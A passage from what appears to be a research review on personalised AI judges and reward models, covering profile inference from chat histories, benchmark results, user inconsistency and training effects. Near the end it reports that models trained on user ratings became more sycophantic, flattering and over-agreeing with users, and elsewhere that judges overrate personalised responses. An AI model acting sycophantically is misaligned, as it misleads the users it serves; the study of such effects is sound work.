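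The model's ratings matched participants' own ratings 24% of the time and differed from them by 1.39 points on average. Two sets of random ratings would have matched 20% of the time and differed by 1.6 points. The model was better at telling which statements fitted a person more than others, with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, of 0.34. It also rated people more favourably than they rated themselves, by 1.69 points for precise communication. When it found no evidence of a behaviour such as snapping at colleagues, it assumed that the person didn't do it, which happened to be right for most participants.

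These self-ratings may also be inaccurate. In 411 reviews of individual traits, participants read the evidence and then adopted the model's rating in 31 cases and chose a compromise in another 42, revising their self-ratings about 18% of the time. They firmly rejected the model's rating twice as often. Some who revised their ratings may have deferred to the quotations they were shown, but others recalled behaviour they had forgotten.

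Shang and colleagues also point out that a person might write long emails and still want short answers from an AI. An accurate description of how someone writes can therefore mislead a judge about what that person likes to read.

### Comparing profiles with users' own statements

Ryan and colleagues tested the profiles that SynthesizeMe writes for judges. When PRISM participants joined, they wrote a sentence or two about what they most wanted from a language model. GPT-4o-mini decided whether each statement was a strong match for a profile inferred from the same person's choices. As a control, it also compared profiles with statements from randomly chosen users.

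| Model that wrote the profile | Match with the right user | Match with a random user |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.5% | Lower |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2% | 46–47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.1% | 46–47% |

Only the 70B model's lead over random pairing was statistically significant. Without the control, 56% might look like a decent result, but a stranger's statement would have matched nearly as often. Correcting for chance in the same way as kappa, and taking 46.5% as the random rate, gives

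$$\frac{0.561 - 0.465}{1 - 0.465} \approx 0.18$$

The result is what one would expect if 18% of the profiles always matched their user and the other 82% matched no better than a stranger's profile would.

One likely reason is that both texts tend to be generic. When Ryan and colleagues grouped the profiles they inferred for Chatbot Arena users, the two largest groups were "Analytical Depth" and "Structured Information", which would suit many people. Users' stated priorities are also a weak standard for judging profiles, because in PRISM they were only loosely related to users' choices. A profile inferred from those choices could therefore be right where the user's own statement was wrong.

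### When preferences change

An inferred profile can become outdated as the user changes. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao et al., 2025) tests how well models handle this with PersonaMem, a benchmark of more than 180 simulated histories, each with up to 60 sessions, in which the user's circumstances and preferences change. The model has to pick the response that best suits the user at that point. GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.0, leading models at the time, were right in only about 50% of cases.

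Newer models do better on a related test. In *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 79.9% at tracking changed preferences when it worked from written memories, and 73.1% when it had the full history in its prompt. The rise from 50% to 80% doesn't measure progress, because the two benchmarks differ too much. Outdated preferences remain a problem for strong models, since GPT-5.5 still relied on one in 25.7% of cases.

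*PersonaMem-v3* distinguishes several patterns in how users' interests change. In 77% of the cases it analysed, the user kept returning to the same interest, and a system could safely treat it as lasting. Other interests faded. Sudden bursts of interest were the hardest to interpret, because a week of questions about Portugal might mean the user is planning a holiday or preparing to move there.

*HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether models can infer a changed preference from a life event before the user mentions the change, as when a new parent starts to want shorter answers. The models' errors were consistent with a tendency to trust earlier evidence over newer evidence. A small pilot by Sun and colleagues found something similar for inferences that were wrong from the start. Over eight rounds of conversation, GPT-5.5 expanded its notes on two made-up users from about 18 inferences each to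 125. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after one of them described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun". The instructions told the models to retain earlier notes, which explains some of this, but no model withdrew an inference because a later message contradicted it.

How the system stores preferences also matters. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) follows one simulated user whose food preferences drift. A memory that retrieved the records most similar to the current request did worse than one in which a model kept rewriting a summary. The retrieval memory had no way to demote old records.

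Rewriting still requires the model to work out why two pieces of evidence conflict. Suppose the applicant shortened every draft in March but asks for more detail in October. Her taste may have changed, she may like short letters and long reports, or the March inference may have been wrong. A system that always keeps the newest note would be right only if her taste had changed. Zhang and colleagues left outdated and conflicting attributes to future work, so their acceptance rates don't measure how well a model handles them.

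It is also unclear how often the problem arises in real use, because the designers of these benchmarks largely decide how often tastes change. In the preference section of *EvoArena* (2026), about 85% of eligible preferences go through one to five planned changes. A judge tuned on such data might learn to expect every preference to change and discard some that real people keep for years.

### When several people share one history

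When a user's tastes seem to change, a different person may be writing. Zhang and colleagues followed common practice in treating each hashed IP address in WildChat as one user, although people on a shared network can have the same address. A couple may also share a paid account. The transcripts could then strongly support every attribute in the resulting profile even though no single person fits the whole profile.

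An annotator would have trouble noticing when a profile combines several people. One example user in Zhang and colleagues' paper is a "generalist" who has asthma and possibly psoriasis, prefers drama films, admires Christopher Nolan and worries about being a target of vandalism. This profile could easily describe one person, but it could also combine members of a household.

Account sharing can severely reduce a judge's accuracy. Suppose the applicant shares an account with her brother and makes 60% of the requests. She always prefers the shorter draft, and he always prefers the longer one. A profile built from their joint history would probably contain "usually prefers short drafts", and a judge that followed it would be right about all of her choices and none of his. A researcher might easily attribute the resulting 60% accuracy to a weak judge or an inconsistent user. Keeping several profiles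 per account, as Choi and colleagues do for one person's different interests, could separate the siblings, but the judge would still have to identify which of them was typing.

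## How well does a judge given an inferred profile predict the user's choices?

A judge with an inferred profile usually predicts a user's choices better than the same judge without one, but often by only a few percentage points. Training a judge on what users in general like has helped more. Showing the judge the user's past choices has also tended to work better than describing the user in words.

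### How the profile reaches the judge

The simplest method adds the profile to a language-model judge's prompt as text, such as "Wants concrete content and dislikes filler". This needs no training, but the model may give the profile too much or too little weight.

A reward model can learn from data how much weight to give a profile. Ryan and colleagues trained a reward model with SynthesizeMe's profiles in its input, but many users had too little history for a profile. Only 18% of the Chatbot Arena training examples included one, compared with 59% for PRISM, so the model had limited opportunity to learn this weighting.

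A third method trains the judge to reason about the user before it scores anything. The system that Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *P-GenRM* reads three of the user's past choices and writes a short profile for the current request. It turns this into criteria with weights $w_k$ that sum to 1, gives each response a mark $s_k$ from 1 to 10 on each criterion, and adds up the result:

$$J = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

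For the applicant's cover letter, the criteria might be content (weighted 0.5), brevity (0.3) and warmth (0.2). If the short draft gets 8, 9 and 4 on these criteria and the long one gets 8, 4 and 9, their weighted scores are 7.5 and 7.0, so the judge picks the short draft. The weights change with the request. For one PRISM user, P-GenRM put 10% of the weight on creativity and depth for a music recommendation. When the same user asked about moral responsibility, it dropped creativity and put 15% on philosophical openness.

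P-GenRM learned this in stages. It began by imitating evaluations written by a stronger model, then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = 0.5\,P + O$$

Here $O$ is 1 if the judge scored the user's chosen response higher and 0 otherwise. $P$ is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the evaluation covered preferences that the user stated or a model inferred. Training therefore uses stated preferences, but the finished judge needs only past choices. In the last stage, the developers dropped $P$ and gave the judge more of the hard pairs.

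### Results for 854 users

Ryan and colleagues' benchmark covers 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM users. The table gives pairwise accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals, for judges based on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the judge had | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with nothing about the user | 56.7% ± 4.1 | 54.4% ± 1.2 |
| Prompt with demographics | | 53.9% ± 1.2 |
| Prompt with memories | 57.6% ± 4.1 | 54.2% ± 1.2 |
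| Prompt with written profile | 53.7% ± 4.1 | 53.8% ± 1.3 |
| Prompt with past examples | 62.0% ± 4.0 | 57.8% ± 1.3 |
| Prompt with profile and past examples | 62.0% ± 4.0 | 57.0% ± 1.3 |
| Training on everyone's data | 71.5% ± 5.1 | 63.5% ± 1.7 |
| Training on everyone's data, plus profiles | 72.2% ± 5.3 | 64.0% ± 1.7 |

Compared with giving the prompted judge no information, giving it past examples raised its accuracy by 5.3 points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues report a 4.4-point gain on Chatbot Arena because they compare against the judge with memories. The PRISM gain is better established because PRISM has many more pairs. On Chatbot Arena, the intervals for the judge with no information and the judge with past examples overlap.

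This judge scored slightly lower with the written profile alone than with no information, and adding the profile to the past examples didn't improve its score. A profile leaves out most of the detail in the choices it summarises, and a strong model can apparently use that detail directly.

Profiles may help weaker judges more. Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.7% on Chatbot Arena with no information and 55.1% with past examples. It scored 59.2% with a profile written using the instruction optimised for the 70B model, and 61.6% with both the profile and examples. These intervals are wide too, but the pattern would make sense if the smaller model struggles to infer a user's reasons on its own.

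Demographics were a poor substitute for history with the larger models. Telling the 70B judge a PRISM user's age, country and other demographics made no clear difference to its score, which was 3.9 points lower than with past examples. The smallest model tested, Llama 3.2 3B, scored higher with demographics (55.0%) than with any of SynthesizeMe's prompts (at most 52.2%), so the advantage of history seems to depend on the judge's ability to interpret it.

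Without a profile, the trained reward model gives every user the same verdict on a pair of responses, but it still beat the best prompted judge by about 10 points on Chatbot Arena and 6 on PRISM. It had learned from thousands of choices what people on each platform tend to like. Adding profiles raised its accuracy by 0.7 and 0.5 points, well within the error. The shortage of profiles in the Chatbot Arena training data may partly explain the small gain there, but most PRISM examples had a profile and the gain was no larger.

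### Why the scores are so low

The benchmark keeps only the pairs on which five generic judges disagreed, so an accuracy of 57% is better than it looks next to the 50% expected from guessing. Ryan and colleagues removed the pairs on which the judges agreed because those choices are often obvious, for example when one response is nonsense.

Testing only on contested pairs lowers every score. Suppose half of a user's ordinary pairs are obvious, and a judge gets 95% of those and 57% of the contested ones right. Its overall accuracy would be 76%. Personal information would help less on this mix, however, because past examples that add 5 points on contested pairs and nothing on obvious ones would add only 2.5 points overall.

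The filter probably also lowered some judges' scores more than others'. Llama 3.3 70B was one of the five models that did the filtering, so the benchmark excludes pairs that were easy for that model. The trained reward models had no part in the filtering, so some of their lead over the prompted judges may come from how the pairs were chosen.

### Do stronger models do better?

Stronger general-purpose models did much better on Chatbot Arena but hardly any better on PRISM. Without a profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.1% on Chatbot Arena and 56.5% on PRISM. SynthesizeMe's prompt lowered the Chatbot Arena score to 66.4% and raised the PRISM score to 57.8%, in single runs. Ryan and colleagues suspect that Google trained its newer models on the public Chatbot Arena data, which would explain why these models did well there without a profile.

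Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested their own system and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on the same benchmark. The standard errors are about 1.5 to 2 points for Chatbot Arena and 0.6 to 1.2 points for PRISM, so a 95% interval would extend about two standard errors on either side of each score.

| Judge | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| o3, no profile | 64.5% | 56.3% |
| o3, SynthesizeMe's prompt | 67.7% | 58.5% |
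| o3, P-GenRM's prompt | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| 8B reward model trained on everyone's data | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM (8B) | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM (8B), average of 24 scorings | 75.9% | 68.1% |

The rise in o3's PRISM score from 58.5% to 63.9% didn't come from better inference alone, because P-GenRM's prompt for o3 also included the user's stated wishes for how an AI should respond and their ratings of what had mattered in past choices. In a smaller test on part of PRISM that separated these sources, o3 scored 62.4% with no information, 63.3% with demographics, 64.0% with a profile it inferred itself, and 64.2% with the user's stated wishes. Combining the inferred profile with the stated wishes and ratings gave 66.2%. An inferred profile thus helped about as much as stated wishes, and using both seemed to help more, although the differences are small and the results come without margins of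 error.

P-GenRM beat a reward model of the same size by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2 on PRISM. One of its variants suggests that this lead came from using each person's history, rather than from learning general tastes from its training data, which came from the same two platforms. Of the 24 scorings in the last row, 16 are based on the user's own history and 8 on the histories of similar users. With only those 8, accuracy fell to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, well below the accuracy of a single scoring based on the user's own choices.

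The effect of history length is harder to interpret. On Chatbot Arena, P-GenRM scored 59.8% with one past choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. Zhang, Lin and colleagues argue that at least three choices are needed to see a consistent pattern, but it would be surprising if a third choice really added 8 points and a fourth added nothing. Ryan and colleagues found that their prompted judge improved more steadily, by about 0.8 points per additional choice, up to 15 choices.

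A more recent test, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), used people's own requests and memories. Its 87 participants extracted a profile and up to 100 recent requests from their ChatGPT accounts. For each selected request, a model wrote one response using nine retrieved memories and another using none, and the participant chose between them. Given the same memories, GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model than o3, correctly predicted 58.1% of the 291 clear preferences. Always picking the response written without memories would have been correct for 55.0%.

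Some benchmarks for personal judges can't show how well a judge predicts a user's choices, because no user chose between the responses. In *Personalized RewardBench*, for example, the "chosen" response follows a personal list of criteria and the "rejected" one violates it. A high score shows that a judge can apply criteria, which is easier than working out what a person will like.

### Does the judge learn about the person?

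*PERSONAJUDGE* directly tests whether a judge has learned about one individual. 32 trained annotators made 4,200 judgments on pairs of responses, deciding which was more helpful or less harmful, or choosing "neutral". The judge saw one to eight of an annotator's judgments as examples and predicted 60 others. With three possible answers, random guessing scores 33%.

Some of the examples also came with reasons, which the annotator gave aloud while watching a replay of their own work. Others came with a log of what the annotator had clicked on and how long they had looked at it. The reasons helped the judge, but the logs made it worse than examples alone. Reasons took about five times as long to collect as logs.

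| Judge | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| With examples, average of all 64 set-ups | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eight examples with reasons | 58.1% | 55.8% |

The last row is the recommended set-up, which beat the same model without examples by 9.9 and 5.8 points. The 9.9-point gain is the study's headline result, but a repeat would probably find a smaller one, because it was the largest gain among many combinations and only just reached statistical significance ($p = 0.046$).

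To test whether the examples carried personal information, the researchers replaced them with another annotator's. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points for harmlessness and 4.4 for helpfulness, so the examples carried some information about the individual, but not much. Always predicting each annotator's most frequent answer, without reading the responses, did about as well as the judge on both tasks.

The researchers also looked at the roughly one-fifth of cases where an annotator disagreed with the majority. A judge that predicts the consensus gets none of these right. Theirs recovered the annotator's answer 37% of the time for harmlessness and 36% for helpfulness, but random guessing would get 33%, so this is only weak evidence that the judge captures individual views. Annotators who often disagreed with the others were also harder to predict in general, which is discouraging because people with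 unusual tastes have the most to gain from a personal judge.

### Predicting satisfaction with each response

The applicant may dislike both drafts even if a judge correctly predicts which one she would choose. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a judge that predicts how a user would score a single response from 1 to 5. Their data are Chinese-language conversations in which people planned meals, gifts, trips or a course of study and scored each response. To predict someone's scores for travel planning, the judge uses a memory built from that person's scores in the other kinds of task. The memory records how generously the person scores, and what separated their 3s from 4s and their 4s from 5s.

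The judge's scores may still be too high or too low for a particular person, so Wang and colleagues *calibrate* them, meaning that they adjust the scores to fit how that person has scored before. The simpler of their two methods shifts every score by the same amount:

$$\tilde{y} = \text{round}\big(\hat{y} + \mu_{\text{past}} - \mu_{\text{judge}}\big)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the judge's score for a response, $\mu_{\text{past}}$ is the average of the user's past scores, and $\mu_{\text{judge}}$ is the average of the judge's scores for the current task. Results below 1 become 1, and results above 5 become 5. If the applicant's past scores average 3.6 and the judge's scores average 4.4, a predicted 4 becomes 3.2, which rounds to 3. Wang and colleagues count a user as satisfied at 4 or above, so the prediction changes from satisfied to not satisfied.

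The other method ranks the predicted scores and gives them the same distribution as the user's past scores. If a fifth of their past scores were 3 or lower, the lowest fifth of the predictions become 3 or lower.

The table shows the effect for 20 of the users. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement with their scores. F1 combines the share of disappointing responses that the judge found with the share of its warnings that were correct, and a perfect F1 is also 1.

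| Judge | Correlation | F1 for dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no memory | 0.139 | 0.046 |
| With memory | 0.300 | 0.351 |
| With memory, scores shifted | 0.353 | 0.393 |
| With memory, spread matched | 0.338 | 0.405 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, with memory, spread matched | 0.421 | 0.416 |

Memory made the largest difference. Without it, the judge missed nearly all the disappointing responses. But even with a correlation of 0.421, the judge's scores account for only about 18% of the variation in users' scores.

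Part of that agreement probably comes from knowing how generous each person is. On the full set of 90 users, the Qwen judge with memory reached a correlation of 0.36. Copying the user's score for the most similar past response, without assessing the new one, reached 0.33. Knowing that the applicant is a harsh marker helps to predict her score for one draft, but not which of two drafts she prefers. Calibration cannot help with that choice either, because neither method can place the judge's lower-scored draft above its higher-scored one.

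### Two biases towards personalisation

Judges also tend to give too much weight to what they know about a user. Zhang and colleagues, whose work on extracting attributes from WildChat is in the previous section, found this at two later stages, when judges decide which attributes matter for a request and when they rate a response that uses them.

**Relevance.** Three annotators and five models judged whether a user's attribute should affect the response to a request, for 3,969 pairs of requests and attributes. Each annotator said yes for about 20% of the pairs, while the models said yes for 40% to 60%. The models also agreed with one another (average kappa 0.60) more than the annotators did (0.43), and agreement between models and annotators was lower still (0.30). A vote among several models would therefore do little to correct their bias toward saying yes.

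In one case, a user whose profile included the attribute "creative" asked for the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, labeled the attribute relevant because a creative person might like more examples. A judge that uses this reasoning could score a response higher for a digression about composing when the user only wanted a definition.

Training largely fixed this problem. Rewording the prompt had brought only marginal gains, so Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3-4B for matching the annotators' majority vote. The published scores imply roughly these counts for every 100 attributes, of which the annotators considered about 17 relevant:

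| Qwen3-4B | Attributes it called relevant | Of those, relevant to the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61 | 16 |
| After training | 19 | 12 |

The trained model still missed about a third of the relevant attributes. The test also seems to have used only about five requests, so it is unclear how well the improvement would generalize.

In the next stage, the five models wrote responses using only attributes that the annotators had judged relevant. The annotators and models then compared each response with a generic one, on a scale where 3 means no preference and 5 means a strong preference for the personalised response. The annotators' average rating was 3.18, and they rated 54.6% of the personalised responses no better than the generic ones. The models' average ratings ranged from 3.41 to 4.02.

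Several of the open models gave higher ratings to responses that explicitly mentioned the user's traits, with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning". The annotators were indifferent to such phrases. GPT-5.4 was nearly indifferent too, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated these responses 0.39 points lower. The models that used such phrases most in their own writing also rewarded them most as judges. The evidence is thin because it covers only five models, but it suggests that developers shouldn't let a model judge its own personalised responses.

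Zhang and colleagues trained several small reward models on the annotators' ratings, but the models' scores correlated with those ratings at only about 0.3, no better than the stronger prompted judges. However, the annotators were judging on behalf of strangers, and their ratings correlated at only 0.325 with one another, so there may not have been much of a shared standard to learn.

The bias also appeared in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where participants judged for themselves. When they had a clear preference, they chose the response written with memories 45.0% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose it 67.2% of the time, and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 chose it 81.1% of the time. Instructing the writing model to use memories as much as possible made users like the results less.

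This study got better predictions by training a judge. A model scored each pair on about a dozen features, such as length and unwarranted assumptions about the user, and the judge learned from other participants' choices how much weight to give each one. It predicted 72.8% of clear preferences. Some of that accuracy may come from recognising the habits of the models that wrote the responses, since participants mostly disliked the personalised responses from Gemini and liked those from Claude. The published figures suggest that a rule based only on which model had written a pair, and what people usually preferred from that model, would have scored about 64%.

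### How far do users' own inconsistencies limit a judge?

People don't always make the same choice twice, which limits how accurately a judge can predict their choices. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. This rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the 68.0% could easily be off by 10 points in either direction.

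It is tempting to treat 68% as the highest accuracy a judge could reach, but this may be too pessimistic. Both of the user's choices contain some randomness, while a judge has to match only one of them. Suppose that each time she compares two responses, she picks the one she really prefers with probability $a$. Her two choices then agree with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

This equals 0.68 when $a = 0.8$, so she would repeat only 68% of her recorded choices. A judge that always predicted her real preference would still match 80% of them.

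That is the most optimistic case, because it spreads the randomness evenly over all the pairs. At the other extreme, she might be certain about 36% of pairs and choose at random on the other 64%. She would still repeat herself 68% of the time, but a perfect judge would also score only 68%, from the 36% she is sure of and half of the rest. The ceiling for such users is therefore between 68% and 80%. The same calculation for clear preferences gives 74% to 85%, so the learned judge's 72.8% could be close to the ceiling or well below it. These ranges assume that participants' tastes didn't change in three days and that they didn't remember their first answers.

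The ceiling on accuracy will differ between datasets. It may be lower for contested pairs like those in Ryan and colleagues' benchmark, which may be close calls for users as well as for judges. P-GenRM, the best judge so far, predicted 68% of the PRISM choices, so the ceiling for those choices must be at least about that high. Users' inconsistency alone therefore can't explain why prompted Llama judges scored between 54% and 58% on the same benchmark. *PERSONAJUDGE* lists the lack of a repeat test among its limitations. Without one, there is no way to tell how much of its remaining error comes from annotators' inconsistency.

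Inconsistency also affects the profile, since the history contains the same kind of random choices as the test. If the applicant picks the draft she prefers 80% of the time, the chance that all four of her training choices reflect her preferences is $0.8^4$, or 41%. The other 59% of the time, the profile would have to fit at least one choice that went against her taste. Recording how strongly she preferred each draft would help, because the profile could then give more weight to the choices she is likely to repeat.

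## What is lost when the judge replaces the user's own feedback in training?

An assistant trained on a simulated judge's feedback learns what the user's past suggests she would like, but not what she would have said about the response in front of her. In the fullest study to train assistants both this way and on users' own feedback, the two did about equally well. But another simulated judge did most of the scoring, so the study could easily have missed a real loss.

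### Two ways to train on the same conversations

That study is by Jin and colleagues at Meta, whose ranking of 64 candidate responses appeared in the first section. They call their approach Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). One variant learns from what users wrote after a disappointing response, and the other learns from a reward model that is given the user's profile.

Both variants start from English-language WildChat conversations. The researchers kept users who had between three and 100 conversations and who, according to a language model, had given meaningful feedback. A model used each user's messages to write a profile $p$ of up to five points on how that person likes an assistant to respond. The assistant being trained was Llama 3.1 8B.

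The variant called User-Guided Rewrites uses the follow-up messages. Suppose the applicant asks for a cover letter ($x$), gets a full page ($y^-$) and replies "shorter, and don't mention the gap" ($v$). The model $\mathcal{M}$ then revises its own response:

$$y^+ = \mathcal{M}(x, y^-, v)$$

The rewrite becomes the chosen half of a preference pair and the original becomes the rejected half.

User-Based Rewards is the ranking of 64 candidates, and it needs no follow-up. If the candidates are $y^{(1)}$ to $y^{(64)}$ and $r$ is the score from the reward model, the preference pair is:

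$$y^+ = \underset{y^{(n)}}{\arg\max}\; r(y^{(n)} \mid x, p), \qquad y^- = \underset{y^{(n)}}{\arg\min}\; r(y^{(n)} \mid x, p)$$

This variant can therefore learn from requests that the user never followed up on, which is a large practical advantage. Both variants train on their pairs using the DPO objective from the first section, with the profile included in the assistant's input. They differ in whether the user's message or the judge's score determines which response counts as better.

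For the main test, the researchers held out the last five conversations of each of 100 WildChat users. At every turn, OpenAI's o3 judged whether the user would prefer the new assistant's response or ChatGPT's original. The table gives the share of comparisons that each assistant won.

| How the assistant was trained | No profile at use | Profile supplied at use |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.5% | 31.3% |
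| Fresh rewrites that ignore the feedback | 46.3% | 47.3% |
| Rewrites based on the feedback (RLHI) | 52.0% | 54.9% |
| Reward model without a profile | 47.9% | 48.4% |
| Reward model with a profile (RLHI) | 51.3% | 52.5% |

Training on users' own feedback scored 52.0%, compared with 51.3% for training with the profile-based judge. When the assistant also received a profile during use, the scores were 54.9% and 52.5%. Jin and colleagues give no margins of error, and differences this small across 500 conversations could be due to chance.

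Comparing each variant with its own control is more informative. Using the feedback added 5.7 points to rewriting, or 7.6 when a profile was also supplied at use. Giving the reward model a profile added 3.4 points, or 4.1 with a profile at use. As judged by o3, what users wrote about a response therefore helped somewhat more than a summary of their history.

Feedback helped most on opening requests, where it won 57.0% of comparisons, against 50.3% for the profile-based judge. On later turns it did slightly worse than the judge, at 49.9% against 51.7%. One plausible reason is that the rewrites teach an assistant to include from the start what users would otherwise have to ask for.

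The assistant trained with the judge did much better on general quality. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of ordinary requests with no user histories, the assistant trained with the profile-based reward model won 77.9% of comparisons, while the one trained on rewrites won 35.2%. Profiles made little difference here, since the assistant trained with a reward model without profiles won 77.0%.

### Why the near-tie is hard to interpret

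The feedback variant also depended on the judge. Before training, the researchers kept only rewrites that the judge, a profile-based reward model, scored equal to the original or up to one point higher. They excluded larger gaps because these often meant that the request was unclear. Without any quality filtering, the gain over the untrained model shrank from about 23 points to 2.5.

Jin and colleagues attribute this to noise in real feedback, some of which is harmful or contradicts what the user said earlier. They are probably right, but the filter may also remove the feedback that would do most to correct a profile. Suppose the applicant's profile says "prefers brief writing" and she asks for more detail in one letter. The reward model could score the longer rewrite below the original, and the filter would then exclude the pair from training.

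The users had also been replying to ChatGPT, but the researchers kept only the users' messages and replaced ChatGPT's responses with ones from Llama, to avoid training on OpenAI's outputs. If a user complained that ChatGPT had left out the dates, Llama's response may have already included them, so the rewrite would have nothing to fix. This mismatch probably made the feedback look less valuable than it was.

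The evaluator is a bigger problem. Before choosing a winner, o3 inferred its own profile from the user's earlier conversations. When the assistant was given a profile to use in its response, that profile came from the same conversations and prompt. If both models mistook the employer's half-page limit for the user's lasting preference for brevity, the assistant would be rewarded for acting on the mistake. Judges also tend to overrate personalised responses, as the previous section explained. This kind of test can show that an assistant fits the profile, but it is a poor measure of the harm a wrong profile does.

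Ten people also rated 50 turns each. They preferred the feedback-trained assistant to the untrained one 72.6% of the time, and the judge-trained assistant to the untrained one 74.0% of the time. This reverses the order, but the difference is again too small to tell which training worked better. The paper doesn't say that these raters had written the requests, so they were presumably guessing what strangers would like.

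### What a profile cannot contain

A simple argument shows that something must be missing from a judge's verdicts, however good the judge is. The profile is computed from the history, $p = f(H)$. For a given request and two given responses, let $\ell$ be the user's choice. Then

$$I(\ell;\, p \mid x, y_1, y_2) \;\le\; I(\ell;\, H \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

where $I$ measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is the data-processing inequality. Summarising a history can lose information about the user but cannot create any. The model that writes the profile does bring general knowledge about people, which helps it to interpret the history, but it would bring the same knowledge to anyone else with that history.

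The inequality limits the best possible judge. An actual judge may still do better with a profile than with the full history, because models often use very long prompts poorly.

Suppose an employer told the applicant this morning that cover letters must fill two pages. Her request doesn't mention this, and her history ends yesterday. Another user with the same history and request might have no such requirement. Any judge that relies on the history has to treat the two users alike, so if they want different drafts, it will be wrong about at least one of them. A single follow-up from the applicant, such as "it has to be two pages", would tell them apart.

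It is hard to say how often such needs arise, but people's interests do change a lot from one day to the next. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) sorted what people did online, such as watching videos and shopping, into categories of interest. It then measured how much the categories changed between consecutive days:

$$\text{drift} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of categories on the two days. If someone looks at cooking and football on Monday and at cooking and travel on Tuesday, the two days share one of three categories, so the drift is 0.67. Real users averaged 0.63, compared with 0.17 for the synthetic users in a widely used dataset.

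These figures suggest that a judge developed on synthetic users has had little exposure to people whose needs vary as much as real people's do. But the figures concern topics, so they don't show that people's tastes in writing change as fast. A person can ask about football one day and travel the next and want short answers to both.

### Why more training data does not average the error away

A profile can also fail when the history contains everything the judge needs. Jin and colleagues noticed that some WildChat users wanted step-by-step reasoning for mathematics but quick takeaways for everyday advice. A similar user might make 100 requests, wanting short answers to 70 quick questions and long answers to 30 research tasks. The profile "prefers short answers" would fit most of her requests but be wrong for the research tasks.

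A judge that follows this profile is right 70% of the time. Compare it with a judge that understands both of her preferences but makes random mistakes on 30% of all pairs:

| Judge | Right on 70 quick questions | Right on 30 research tasks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows "prefers short answers" | 70 | 0 | 70% |
| Makes random mistakes | 49 | 21 | 70% |

A developer who looked only at pairwise accuracy would see no difference between them, but they would train very different assistants. Suppose that for research tasks a share $q$ of the judge's labels favour the long answer. Let $z$ be the term inside $\sigma$ in the DPO objective when the long answer is the chosen one. It is positive if training has made long answers more likely relative to short ones, and negative if it has done the opposite. The average of the objective over these labels is

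$$q \log \sigma(z) + (1-q)\log \sigma(-z)$$

which is highest when $\sigma(z) = q$, or equivalently when

$$z = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

With random mistakes, $q$ is about 0.7 and $z$ is about 0.85. The assistant learns to write longer answers to research tasks, though less firmly than it would from perfect labels. With the profile, $q$ is 0 and the formula has no finite solution, so training pushes the assistant towards short answers for as long as it runs.

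More data widens the gap. If the mistakes are random, 30 research tasks give a 98% chance that most labels favour the long answer, and 300 tasks make it practically certain. The other judge makes the same mistake for the same reason each time, so its mistakes don't cancel out, and it would be wrong 300 times instead of 30.

A better profile, such as "short answers to quick questions, long ones for research", would solve the problem, but someone has to notice that it is needed. Reporting accuracy separately for each kind of request would help them notice, and so would the user's own feedback. If she replied "can you go into more depth?" after even a few of the research tasks, those messages would produce pairs that favour longer answers, unless a filter based on the old profile removed them.

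### Right about people on average, wrong about the person

Mistakes about individuals can cancel out when researchers combine results from many users. Kirk and colleagues found this when they asked GPT-4o to stand in for the people who returned for PRISM-X. Each participant had talked to four models and ranked them. GPT-4o made its own ranking after reading the transcripts, the person's demographics, and their own descriptions of their values and of how an AI should behave.

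Across all participants, GPT-4o's estimates of preference strength for each model had a 0.99 correlation with the human result, although it put the top two models in the wrong order. It identified one person's favourite in a single trial only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Participants' own numerical ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time, so their inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall.

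Users wrote these profiles themselves, and profiles inferred from chats might do better or worse. A judge like this could help a company decide which assistant to release to everyone, but it would often reward the wrong response if used to train an assistant for one person.

The same study gives some idea of how much could be lost. Kirk and colleagues trained one model to adapt to each participant's own PRISM ratings, and another on all participants' pooled ratings. When participants compared first responses from the study's four models, they chose the personal model in 31.8% of trials and the pooled one in 28.5%. After longer conversations, they rated the personal model only about 1.5 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale. For these users, then, personal feedback added little to what the model learned from the pooled ratings. But the ratings were two years old and few per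 person, and a number carries much less information than a message explaining what was wrong, so more may be lost when the feedback is richer.

Users' own ratings have faults too. Both trained models wrote longer responses than the original model and were more sycophantic, meaning they flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Participants tended to reward these traits. Replacing their ratings with a judge's wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem, because GPT-4o rewarded both traits about as much as participants did.

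### Can a judge recognise a response that fixes the complaint?

RLHI compares finished assistants, while two other studies test whether a judge can tell when a single response does what the user asked for in a follow-up.

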